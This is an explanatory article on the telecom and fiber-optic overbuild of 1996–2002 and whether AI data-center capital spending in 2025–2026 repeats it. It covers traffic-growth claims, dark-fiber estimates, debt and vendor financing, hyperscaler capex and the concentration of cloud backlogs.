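# The telecom and fiber-optic boom of 1996–2001 as an analogy for AI capital spending

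## The telecom boom and bust, 1996–2002

Between 1996 and 2001, American telecom companies borrowed heavily to build networks far larger than their customers would pay for, and many went bankrupt in the bust of 2000–2002. Commentators on artificial intelligence (AI) compare that episode with today's spending on data centers. Some use the comparison to warn that a crash is coming, while others take consolation from it because part of the surplus fiber was later used.

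Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as cables, buildings and servers. Much AI capex comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centers. These are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and Oracle is often included. In telecom the asset was optical fiber, a glass strand that carries data as pulses of light. A strand is "dark" until someone connects the equipment that sends signals through it, and "lit" once they do. Wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) sends many colors of light down one strand at once, which multiplies the strand's capacity without new cable.

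The analogy with AI data centers is mostly with the telecom carriers, rather than with the dot-coms that crashed at about the same time. Smith (2025), in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*, treats the failure of Pets.com and the overbuilding at Global Crossing, an operator of long-distance fiber, as parts of one dot-com story. But the dot-coms ran websites funded mostly by shareholders, and left little besides disappointed shareholders when they failed. The carriers built networks and relied heavily on debt, so a failed carrier left unpaid lenders and a network in the ground.

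### What set off the boom

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the American telephone business to competition, and new carriers rushed to enter the market. Some hoped to rent lines and equipment from the former Bell monopolies and sell local service. Others built long-haul fiber networks between cities and continents. *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Doms 2004), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, counted four firms with nationwide fiber networks in 1990 and ten in 2000. Chicago and Minneapolis each went from about five long-haul firms in 1990 to twenty.

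WDM was spreading rapidly in the same years. Before 1996, by Doms's account, a strand carried a single channel of light. A 1996 system carried eight channels of up to 2.5 gigabits per second (Gb/s) each, or 20 Gb/s in all, and by 2000 the best systems carried 160 channels and 400 Gb/s. A newcomer with modern equipment could offer enormous capacity from the first day, but each improvement also reduced the number of strands needed for a given amount of traffic, and with it the need for the strands the newcomer was still burying.

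That was no problem if demand was nearly limitless, as many people thought. The usual claim was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a U.S. Department of Commerce report from April 1998, credited this estimate to UUNET, a subsidiary of the carrier WorldCom and one of the largest operators of internet backbone links. But the report's introduction stated the doubling as fact, without naming UUNET as the source. The Associated Press then attributed the claim to the government.

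Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs and later at the University of Minnesota, spent years checking the figure. In *off-topic* (2010), a post to a network engineers' mailing list, he traced the Commerce Department's reference to a white paper from the company Inktomi, whose authors got the figure from Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) cites a trade association's report that traces the figure further back, to a WorldCom press release of February 1997.

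It is less clear what UUNET's people meant by the claim. Odlyzko thinks that for most of the period they were describing the capacity of UUNET's own network, not its traffic or that of the whole internet. Yu (2010), in the same *off-topic* thread, remembered a statement about UUNET's traffic over a limited period, and thought it unfair to treat a bad extrapolation as deliberate deception. That may be right about the claim's origin, but it is harder to apply to September 2000, when UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, was still telling people that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

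Measurements showed Internet traffic doubling about once a year. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko uses "doubling" loosely, for anything from 70% to 150% annual growth. He finds that traffic did double every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when the Web arrived, but growth then returned to its earlier pace. Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.5-fold a year (2^(365/100)), compared with 2-fold for doubling once a year.

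Odlyzko also showed that anyone could have caught the error with simple arithmetic. At the end of 1994, the American internet backbone carried about 15 terabytes of traffic a month. Doubling every three months through the end of 2000 would have multiplied that by almost 17 million, enough to give each of 500 million users about 1.5 megabits per second continuously. Most of those users had modems with a maximum speed of 28 kilobits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

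The Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman made the fallback argument that new capacity would create its own demand, and concluded that bandwidth would be chronically scarce. The Swiss academic network SWITCH provides a small test. Its link to the United States was badly congested in late 1998, and the network then tripled the link's capacity within a month. Traffic jumped briefly, then returned to its usual growth path, which averaged 88% a year over almost five years. One academic link can't show how the whole market would behave, but pent-up demand should have been easiest to see on a link whose users were frustrated by congestion.

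### Five hundred against four

Odlyzko's 2002 talk, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, compares the growth of capacity and demand in American long-distance networks between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Carriers increased the miles of fiber strand 5-fold, and wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) raised what each strand could carry 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about 4-fold.

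The 4 looks suspiciously low for a period when the internet was doubling every year, but it is easy to rebuild. In 1997 the internet was still a small part of what long-distance networks carried. Most of the bandwidth went to telephone calls and to private lines, the data links that companies lease for their own use. Set the 1997 total at 100 and let each part grow at the rate Odlyzko gives:

| Use | Share, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years |
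|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 10 × 2⁴ = 160 |
| Private lines | 45 | 40% | 45 × 1.4⁴ ≈ 173 |
| Voice | 45 | 10% | 45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 66 |
| Total | 100 | | ≈ 399 |

If the first row used the 100-day doubling and the others stayed the same, internet traffic would double 14.6 times in four years, rising from 10 to roughly 250,000, and total demand would grow about 2,500-fold. A builder who believed the claim could therefore expect a shortage even after a 500-fold increase in capacity. James Crowe, the head of the long-haul carrier Level 3, drew that conclusion in 2000, telling financial analysts that the supply of American fiber could not possibly meet demand within the next few years.

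The 500-fold figure is for potential capacity, or what the networks could have carried if their owners had lit every strand with the best equipment on sale. Nobody bought all that equipment, and Odlyzko thought the excess was smaller in optical gear and routers than in fiber. Estimates of the WDM gain also differ. Doms's figures for the best systems, 20 Gb/s in 1996 and 400 Gb/s in 2000, imply a 20-fold gain. The periods don't quite match Odlyzko's, but using the smaller gain would reduce the 500 to about 100, which is still far more than 4.

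Laser Focus World reported a comparison that needs no growth rates at all. Odlyzko estimated average American backbone traffic in late 2002 at about 300 Gb/s. A single strand with 80 channels of 10 Gb/s could carry more than twice that. (No carrier could really have put it all on one strand, since the traffic was going to different places.)

### How much of the fiber was dark

Two figures for unused fiber are often repeated, but both are poorly sourced. One is that only 2.7% of the fiber was in use in 2002, and the other is that 85% to 95% was still unused years after the crash.

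The 2.7% figure is repeated second-hand, for instance in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion among network operators, without a primary source. It closely resembles a Merrill Lynch estimate from March 2001 that carriers were using an average of 3% of American network capacity. In Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001), the bank's analysts explained that they had estimated the number of active lines, the length of connections and the bandwidth each connection took, and compared the result with available capacity. Their estimate therefore measures average traffic as a share of capacity that was already switched on, not how many strands were dark. Average use is normally far below 100% because carriers build for peak hours and keep spare routes for breakdowns, and in the late 1980s it was about 15%. Another possible source is an even narrower figure in TheWHIR's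 *TeleGeography Releases Metro Fiber Data* (2002), which put business internet connections in the top American markets at under 3% of lit long-haul capacity.

The 95% figure does refer to fiber strands. The Deseret News reported in June 2001 that only 5% of fiber in the ground was active. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) gave an estimate that 95% was dark, in cable that often stopped just yards from the homes and offices it was meant to reach. Smith gives no source for the claim that 85% to 95% of fiber was unused four years after the bubble burst. Newspapers had already published the top of that range in 2001, so the claim may rest on an older estimate.

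People in the industry disputed the 5% at the time. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) suggested that the figure had gained credibility because it was close to Merrill Lynch's 3%, although the bank's estimate of the share of fiber that carriers had lit was 35%. The consultancy TeleChoice studied 22 routes between American cities and found that about 150 of 690 strands were lit on an average route, or 22% (Channel Futures, 2001). OFS Fitel, a fiber manufacturer, told Hardy that the historical range was 30% to 60%. The company, which had a commercial interest in demand for fiber, also forecast a capacity shortage by the winter of 2002. It took Merrill Lynch's updated average of 10.7% and assumed that peak traffic was ten times higher, while Merrill Lynch thought the multiple was about five or six. In early 2003 an analyst at the research firm RHK still put traffic at only 5% to 15%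 of the backbone capacity that carriers had fully equipped.

Perhaps a fifth to a third of long-haul fiber strands were lit. The research firm TeleGeography put the share at a tenth, with a tenth of the possible channels in use on those strands. Its estimates imply that about 1% of potential capacity was in service, which is the measure to compare with Odlyzko's 500-fold figure.

These percentages don't measure how much money the carriers wasted, because most of the cost of a route is in the right of way and the digging. Once the trench is open, extra strands are cheap, so a carrier that expects any growth will install far more than it needs (some cables held 432). A mostly dark cable can therefore be a sensible purchase. It is harder to justify twenty parallel trenches into Chicago, since the digging has to be paid for each time.

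### The money and the collapse

Capital spending by publicly traded telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to Doms. These totals include cellular networks, the local networks of the former Bell companies and their new rivals, and long-distance telephone firms, as well as the long-haul builders, so the 2000 peak overstates what was spent on surplus fiber. Much of the money went to switches and other electronics. In a 1998 government survey, communications companies put 72% of their capital spending into information-processing equipment. Still, the long-haul builders' spending rose and then fell more than any other group's, in both dollars and percent. The new local carriers cut their spending by nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002.

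Carriers had to pay for a network before they could sell service on it, and they raised much of the money by selling bonds. They owed interest on those bonds whether or not customers had arrived. They also had strong reason to undercut one another, because so many networks ran along the same routes and carrying another gigabit cost so little extra.

Equipment makers also lent money. In vendor financing, a supplier lends to a customer or invests in it, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's goods. Lucent, AT&T's former equipment business, sold to young carriers this way. Each loan helped produce a sale, so Lucent's revenue looked healthy as long as the borrowers could keep raising money elsewhere. When a borrower failed, Lucent lost both the loan and the customer.

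Carriers could also inflate their reported revenue by swapping network capacity with each other. Each carrier could book the capacity it gave up as a sale, although no outside customer had bought anything. Global Crossing, which filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, was one of the carriers that did this.

In June 2002 WorldCom admitted that it had falsely booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs, mostly fees for using other carriers' lines, as capital expenditure. Capital costs are deducted from profit over several years rather than all at once, so the switch turned losses into profits. Part of the investment WorldCom reported for 2001 therefore never took place. The company went bankrupt that July, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. According to the Communications of the ACM, more than 60 telecom companies had failed by 2002.

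After investors took fright, the condition of a carrier's network hardly affected its spending. Suppliers told Hardy that carriers were setting their budgets to please Wall Street rather than to handle their traffic. Ed DeLong, an engineering executive at the carrier Broadwing, told him that it was now very good to run out of connection points for customers, which had once been considered very bad.

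The telecom bust hurt the wider economy mainly through cuts in equipment orders. Doms estimates that telecom companies cut their purchases of information technology by $22 billion in 2001, more than two-thirds of the total fall in American business spending on it. Dot-coms accounted for much less of the decline between 2000 and 2002, either 7.5% or 13% depending on the method. These estimates are rough, and Doms warns against taking the telecom one literally. It assumes that carriers cut capex by 20% in 2001, while company accounts show a 25% cut and the Census Bureau's survey shows only 7%. But even if the estimates were well off, telecom would still account for more of the decline than the dot-coms.

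### The dispute over causes

Odlyzko blames the people who wrote the business plans, saying they did so in "willful disregard of real demand." Better numbers were available early, which supports his charge. Coffman and Odlyzko's *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) had already found growth of about 100% a year. It also cited an interview that gave readers grounds for suspicion, in which WorldCom's John Sidgmore said that UUNET's bandwidth was growing tenfold a year while its internet revenue was only doubling.

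Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond paper, that the boom and bust make sense only in light of the changes in technology and regulation that set off the boom. Forecasts of the market became highly uncertain, and then turned out badly wrong. If they are right, a builder in 1998 may have been making a reasonable bet under unfamiliar conditions. Doms's account of the incentives lends some support to this reading. A network that reaches twenty cities is worth more than two that reach ten each, and companies expected whichever finished first to win the market. Each therefore had a reason to build big and fast, even if their combined plans made no sense.

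Global Crossing does not fit Odlyzko's explanation well. According to his own paper, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, the company planned on traffic growth of 100% a year, which was about right, and went bankrupt anyway. It had debts to service and rivals with spare capacity, so forecasting total traffic correctly was not enough. The false growth rate probably better explains why investors paid for so many networks at once than why any one of them failed.

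The telecom analyst Lawrence Gasman blamed the regulator, and he had a point. The glut in long-haul fiber existed alongside a shortage of fast connections to homes and offices, and Doms thought complex telecom regulation made it hard to predict when faster connections would become widespread. More people on fast lines would have increased traffic on the backbone, but perhaps not by much. Odlyzko calculated that a broadband household in 2002 averaged about 10 kilobits per second over the day, so even 30 million more such households would have added about 300 Gb/s, less than one well-equipped fiber strand could carry.

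## The case that AI spending repeats the telecom overbuild

Global Crossing forecast its traffic about right and still went bankrupt. Critics of AI spending can therefore accept that AI is useful and that demand for it is growing. They worry that a handful of companies are building so much, increasingly with borrowed money, that even respectable growth in demand would be too little for those companies.

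Paul Kedrosky, an investor and a research fellow at MIT, has made this case since 2025. In a July 2025 post that Willison (2025) excerpted, he put AI data center capex at about a fifth of the railroads' peak share of GDP, and rising quickly. That December he told the economist Paul Krugman, in *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*, that AI was "considerably ahead of where we were in the telecom bubble." In March 2026 he told the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *‘Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.’*, that AI was probably one of the five largest capex bubbles in history. He says such bubbles end in a series of crashes, when the assets can't earn enough to service the debt that paid for them. He doesn't think this makes AI frivolous, since railroads were also a very good idea, and their owners eventually abandoned roughly half the track they had laid in the peak periods of the mid-19th century.

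Kedrosky calls this a rational bubble, meaning that everyone in it has a sensible reason to build. A developer who leases a data center to a hyperscaler has a tenant with excellent credit. An AI company that expects only two or three survivors will accept losses now to be one of them. Electric power is scarce, so anyone who might need it later wants to secure sites today. Doms described a similar race among the telecom carriers.

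Mark Cuban, who ran an internet broadcasting company in the late 1990s, defended Alphabet's capex in July 2026 with an argument that also supports Kedrosky's point. "Kind of like 1998 and buying all the servers and bandwidth we could find," he wrote in a post that Webull quoted. He reasoned that no company wants to win the market and then run out of capacity. That is good advice for one company, but if five companies follow it, together they build enough capacity for all five to win the same market.

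### How big was telecom?

Kedrosky's 2025 comparison put AI capex at 1.2% of American GDP and the telecom peak at 1.0%, according to an October 2025 Bloomberg column by Justin Fox, republished by Advisor Perspectives. The telecom figure appears to come from a later boom. Noah Smith (2025), in *Will data centers crash the economy?*, noticed that Kedrosky's chart uses the level for 2020, when carriers were installing 5G and more fiber. Smith instead used Doms's total of about $120 billion for 2000, or around 1.2% of that year's GDP. He thought Kedrosky's argument still held, because AI spending had already reached that share of GDP and was continuing to rise.

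Doms counted the carriers' own capex, some of it spent abroad. The Census Bureau's figures usually run about 10% lower, which would bring the peak down to about 1.1%. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives a higher estimate of about 1.5% but doesn't list what it includes. That share of GDP in 2000 was about $154 billion, $33 billion more than Doms found, so the estimate presumably covers more than the carriers' own capex. Fox used a much wider measure, all private investment in information-processing equipment and software. It peaked at 4.6% of GDP at the end of 2000, and most of it was unrelated to telecom.

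### How big is AI?

Wachter and Wachter add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies spent $381 billion in 2025, and as of June 2026 they were forecast to spend $755 billion that year. The economists estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, although none of the companies had issued formal guidance that far ahead.

The 2026 forecast already looks low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by late October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone were guiding to $720–740 billion, compared with $690 billion for the same four in the June forecast. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft made the only cut since July, lowering its guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

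Dividing these totals by American GDP is somewhat misleading, because the companies build worldwide and also spend on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The research institute Epoch AI tries to count only AI investment inside the United States. It adds up data center construction, networking equipment, and business spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend. The result is about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026.

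| Measure | Telecom era | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of the main companies (Slok) | 1.2% (2000) | 1.4% (2025), 3.1% (2027, forecast) |
| Capex of five companies, worldwide (Wachter and Wachter) | about 1.5% (peak) | 1.2% (2025), 2.4% (2026, forecast), 3.4% (2027, estimate) |
| AI investment inside the US (Epoch AI) | – | about 0.8% (early 2026) |
| All information-processing equipment and software (Advisor Perspectives) | 4.6% (late 2000) | 4.4% (mid-2025) |

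Epoch AI's 0.8% is more fairly compared with the increase in telecom spending than with Doms's total. That total is higher than 0.8%, but it includes everything the carriers spent, while Epoch AI leaves out the computers that businesses would have bought anyway. Telecom spending rose by nearly 0.6% of GDP between 1995 and 2000, so by this measure AI was already ahead in early 2026.

Another way to adjust for geography is to use Epoch AI's assumption that about 70% of data center networking spending is in the United States, in line with where the hyperscalers build. Applying that share to the five companies' 2026 forecast reduces it from 2.4% of GDP to about 1.7%, which is still above every estimate of the telecom peak.

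The wide measure is the best evidence against Kedrosky's claim about size. In the late 1990s businesses of every kind were buying computers and software, and Fox concluded in October 2025 that AI was not yet as big a force as tech and telecom combined had been. Hyperscaler capex has roughly doubled since then, so his conclusion may no longer hold. He was more worried about individual companies. Oracle's capex over the previous four quarters was 46.5% of its revenue, a higher share than WorldCom's at any time in the 1990s.

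A large investment isn't necessarily an overbuild. Wachter and Wachter use the spending to infer what the companies expect. If the companies at least break even on their last dollar of investment, spending on this scale implies that productivity in the AI sector will rise about 2.7-fold. They also warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Their argument is weak because it assumes that the companies' expectations are sound. Anyone who had applied the same reasoning to the carriers in 1999 would have predicted a bandwidth boom big enough to pay for their networks.

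### The speed of the climb

In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks the thing to watch is the change in investment's share of GDP, not the level of spending. If an industry's investment holds steady at 3% of GDP, it is growing only as fast as the economy. Investment raises growth while its share of GDP is rising and lowers growth when the share falls.

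Slok projects that data center capex will rise from 0.6% of GDP in 2023 to 3.1% in 2027, an increase of 2.5 percentage points. By his estimate, telecom spending rose 0.4 points in the late 1990s, and housing rose 2.2 points between the mid-1990s and 2005. Data center capex should also rise faster, by about 0.85 points a year from 2025 to 2027, compared with 0.5 for housing and 0.15 for telecom during their fastest periods.

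Slok's figure for the telecom rise looks too small. Doms's $47 billion for 1995 was about 0.6% of GDP and his $121 billion for 2000 was about 1.2%, a rise of nearly 0.6 points. Slok has the same peak, so he probably starts from a later year or a broader base. Even after this correction, the expected rise in AI spending is more than four times as large as telecom's. That AI's rise is larger doesn't depend much on forecasts, because on Slok's figures AI's share of GDP rose by 0.8 points between 2023 and 2025, more than telecom's rose in its whole boom.

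Slok warns that a boom that adds 0.85 points a year could unwind at a similar pace. Telecom carriers' capital spending, as a share of GDP, fell about three times as fast as it had risen. The share took five years to gain less than 0.6 points, then lost more than 0.7 points in two. By 2002 spending was down to $49 billion, or about 0.45% of GDP, a smaller share than before the boom.

Some of the damage from a reversal in AI spending would fall on other countries. Cancelling orders for imported equipment doesn't lower American GDP, because imports don't add to it in the first place. Kedrosky told Krugman that the chip maker TSMC now accounts for roughly 15% of Taiwan's GDP.

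### Profits and borrowing

For a long time, the standard reply to the telecom comparison was that carriers borrowed while hyperscalers paid from profits. In March 2026, Barchart's *Are we heading toward another dot com crisis* still reported that the largest tech companies were funding most AI investment from their own operating cash. Thompson made a similar point in response to Kedrosky's railroad story, noting that some of the richest companies in history were doing the building. But in January 2026, *Financing the AI boom*, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had already forecast that companies would have to turn from cash flow to debt because their plans were so large, although it judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate.

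The five big companies did turn to debt. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $556.9 billion on capex and took in $542.9 billion from operations, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). Free cash flow, which is operating cash minus capex, went from a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier to a deficit of $14 billion. This was the first time capex had exceeded operating cash in records going back to 2011. The companies also cut share buybacks by 83%.

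Alphabet reported negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion for the third quarter, its second negative quarter in a row. The main cause was capex of $51.4 billion, though a European Commission fine and stocking up on chips that it sells to others also contributed. The company raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and $29 billion by borrowing. Microsoft could still pay for its own construction with $18.6 billion left over in the quarter, but it sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bond sale since 2017.

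Profits no longer cover all of the five companies' spending, but the $14 billion gap is only 2.5% of the total. If Alphabet stopped building, it would have a very large cash surplus, while a telecom carrier that stopped with its network half built would still have owed interest.

Stopping would be harder than that suggests, though. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations, which together exceed five years of capex at the 2026 rate. According to Wachter and Wachter, Microsoft's leases that had not yet started grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. The companies will have to pay these bills whether or not customers come, just as telecom carriers had to pay interest on their debt.

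Borrowing has also grown quickly across the industry. *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* (Thoelcke, 2026) cites a CNBC report that companies issued about $680 billion of AI-related debt in the first ten months of 2026, five times as much as in 2023. Hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe), up from less than 1% in 2024.

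The resemblance to telecom varies by borrower. Thoelcke thinks Alphabet and Meta have enough operating cash to get through a shortfall in demand, though their shares would fall painfully. Oracle is in a weaker position, with $117.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of August and negative free cash flow of $5.4 billion in its latest quarter. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, is weaker still. It has $87 billion of liabilities and $4 billion of equity, a balance sheet similar to those of telecom borrowers in 2001.

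Some of the debt doesn't appear on the hyperscalers' books. In the usual arrangement, as Kedrosky described it to Krugman, an outside investor puts money into a separate company that exists only to own a data center, and a hyperscaler agrees to lease the building. The company then sells securities that pay out of the rent. Meta, for instance, is paying for 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Others must fund the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will rent the sites once they open.

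Buyers of these securities are relying on Meta to pay its rent, which it very likely will. That is much safer for them than lending to Global Crossing was. Kedrosky objects that they have no reason to care whether anyone needs the data center. He adds that a tenant that leaves early may owe close to the present value of all the remaining rent, so a lender can end up better off and use the money to build more.

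### Suppliers who fund their customers

Much as Lucent financed its customers, chip makers and cloud companies now invest in AI companies that buy their chips or rent their computers. Kedrosky says this circular flow of money makes demand look greater than it is. He doesn't consider it malfeasance, because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is investing in customers to keep them away from rival chips.

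The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has tried to measure these deals in its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026), summarized in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026). In 14 transactions since 2023, investors provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. Hyperscalers were the leading investors, and most of the financing and commitments involve a handful of recipients, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

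Suppose a cloud company buys shares in an AI lab, lends it money and signs it up as a customer. If the lab gets into trouble, the shares fall, the loan may go bad and the expected sales disappear, all at the same time. The IMF calls this wrong-way risk. Lucent ran the same risk with smaller sums. Together, Lucent, Nortel and Cisco had committed about $13.6 billion in customer loans, based on figures from the investor Tomasz Tunguz.

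Today's deals differ from the telecom ones. Much of the money is equity, which has no repayment date, so a struggling lab can't default on it. The recipients have also committed to spend more than they are being given. Even if they spent the whole $950 billion on their investors' products, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new backers to meet their commitments. This makes the deals less circular than the carriers' capacity swaps, but it also means that the investors are counting on revenue the labs have yet to earn.

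The IMF has grown more worried during 2026. In April, it noted that some AI companies relied increasingly on circular financing but said the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently." By October, it had named an AI-driven market correction as one of the three main risks to the financial system.

A supplier can suffer badly without going bankrupt. Cisco survived the telecom bust, but its shares lost 76% of their value between the start of 2000 and the end of 2002. Shares in Corning, which made the fiber, lost 92%.

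### Damodaran and the lenders

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, expects an AI crash to hurt more than the crash of 2000 did. The Decoder's *NYU finance professor Damodaran warns an AI crash could hit harder* describes a podcast in which he contrasts the dot-com era with an AI industry that needs huge physical investment and finances much of it with debt. If those debts go bad, the losses can spread beyond shareholders to society at large.

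The contrast holds for Pets.com but not for indebted network builders like WorldCom and Global Crossing, so a debt-funded technology bust would not be new. The last one suggests that debt doesn't guarantee a disaster for the rest of the economy. Slok describes the recession that followed the telecom collapse as the mildest since the Second World War. People who share Damodaran's view should worry about a bust of that kind at two or three times the size.

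It also matters who holds the debt. Vamvakidis and Wu report that pension funds and insurers have been moving into hard-to-sell assets, and that some hold private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies. They recommend limits on borrowing in AI and private credit, including tougher capital and concentration requirements for banks exposed to them.

Damodaran has been blunter about the lenders. "Who are these lunatics who are lending money to the data centers?" he asked in June 2026, as quoted in Benzinga's *'Who Are These Lunatics?'* (2026), with CoreWeave as his example. He argues that they set loan terms by the growth story that excites shareholders, when they should look at the cash a borrower earns now. Shareholders can get rich if the story comes true, but lenders get only the interest. The telecom carriers' bondholders made the same mistake of lending on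 a growth story in return for only interest.

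## The case that AI demand is different

Most people who reject the telecom comparison point out that AI data centers have customers waiting, whereas Global Crossing's lenders were betting on customers who had yet to appear. Owners say their data centers fill up almost as fast as they open.

The blogger Martin Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, sets out the argument in detail. In telecom, better optics kept adding capacity that nobody needed, but in AI, he argues, chip improvements are slowing down and demand is speeding up. People are moving from chatbots to agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. He cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems of several agents used fifteen times as many. (Tokens are the fragments of words that language models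 read and write, and sellers usually charge by the token.)

Alderson's telecom history is less reliable. He says that overestimating growth fourfold each year for three years makes a forecast 256 times too high, but the correct figure is 64. He also describes demand for bandwidth as linear, but it was growing exponentially, and that growth didn't protect the carriers.

GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, makes a different argument, based on profits. Its paper *Are we seeing another dot-com moment?*, by Aquije Ballon and Ortiz Chavez, splits the returns on large American companies' shares into dividends, earnings growth, and increases in what investors pay per dollar of earnings. Technology shares rose between 1997 and 1999 mainly because investors paid more per dollar of earnings, whereas most of the return between 2023 and 2025 came from higher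 earnings.

This is some comfort to shareholders, but it doesn't test whether anyone needs the data centers. A building boom also flatters earnings, because a chip maker books its sale at once while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Aquije Ballon and Ortiz Chavez themselves warn that companies now carry much more debt relative to equity than in the dot-com years. (The association's members sell network connections to the AI industry, so it has some stake in the boom.)

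### What the sellers report

The best evidence that AI demand is different comes from the big cloud businesses' results for July to September 2026. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release reports 48% growth at Azure, its cloud platform. Amazon (2026) reports 39% growth at Amazon Web Services (AWS), to $46 billion. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, according to Haranas's *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (2026). All three grew faster than in the previous quarter, based on the rates in a Chinese market report, 中财网's *AI基建万亿美元订单托底 云厂商分化加剧* (2026).

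The companies also have large backlogs of signed orders they have not yet delivered. Microsoft's was $677 billion, up 73% in a year, though it covers all of the company's commercial products. Amazon's cloud backlog was $578 billion and had at least doubled, according to 鲍's (2026) account of its earnings call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Google's figure is less certain. 王 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*, puts it at 3.7 trillion, presumably in yuan, or roughly half a trillion dollars.

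| Cloud business | Growth, second quarter 2026 | Growth, third quarter 2026 | Signed backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 43% | 48% | $677 billion (all commercial products) |
| Amazon Web Services | 37% | 39% | $578 billion |
| Google Cloud | 82% | 103% | roughly $500 billion |

Every number in the table comes from the sellers. Revenue is the most reliable, since customers have already received the service. But Google's growth rate overstates demand for its data centers, because the company has begun selling computers built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, for customers to install elsewhere. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth but said that growth without them was still very strong.

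Executives also say they can't build fast enough. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in late October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had already said that customers had booked AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*). He told investors that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

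James Crowe of Level 3 said much the same in 2000, but he was forecasting a shortage when most fiber was dark. Hood and Jassy are describing a current shortage, and their sales are growing quickly enough to make the claim believable.

Rental prices provide evidence about demand from outside the big three. In mid-October 2026, customers paid an average of about $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A chip rented around the clock at the lower price brings in about $24,000 a year, before electricity, the building and interest. So a four-year-old chip still earns substantial revenue, which most dark fiber never did. The two prices cover different deals, so the gap between them doesn't prove that sellers have to discount.

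It is less clear how heavily the chips are used. Alderson says that utilization is very high, but his evidence is that a hyperscaler told him it ran short of capacity at peak times. Bookings don't measure use either, since a customer can reserve chips and leave them idle. The 3% figure for telecom networks was average use, so neither peak use nor bookings can fairly be compared with it.

### Two customers

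Much of the backlog comes from two AI labs. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts signed by OpenAI and $671.5 billion by Anthropic. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, has signed for $70.9 billion. These totals use the contracts' face value, which in some cases is an upper limit that the labs may never reach.

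On these figures, OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure equals 37% of Microsoft's whole backlog, and the two labs' $248 billion of contracts with Amazon equal 43% of the AWS backlog. These shares are rough because the labs have probably already used part of the contracts. Oracle is more exposed, because its roughly $300 billion on the list comes entirely from OpenAI.

Smaller suppliers also depend on a few buyers. According to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), one customer provided 30% of CoreWeave's revenue in the September quarter, and one provided 33% of the revenue of Nebius, which also rents out AI computing. Their filings identify such customers only by a letter.

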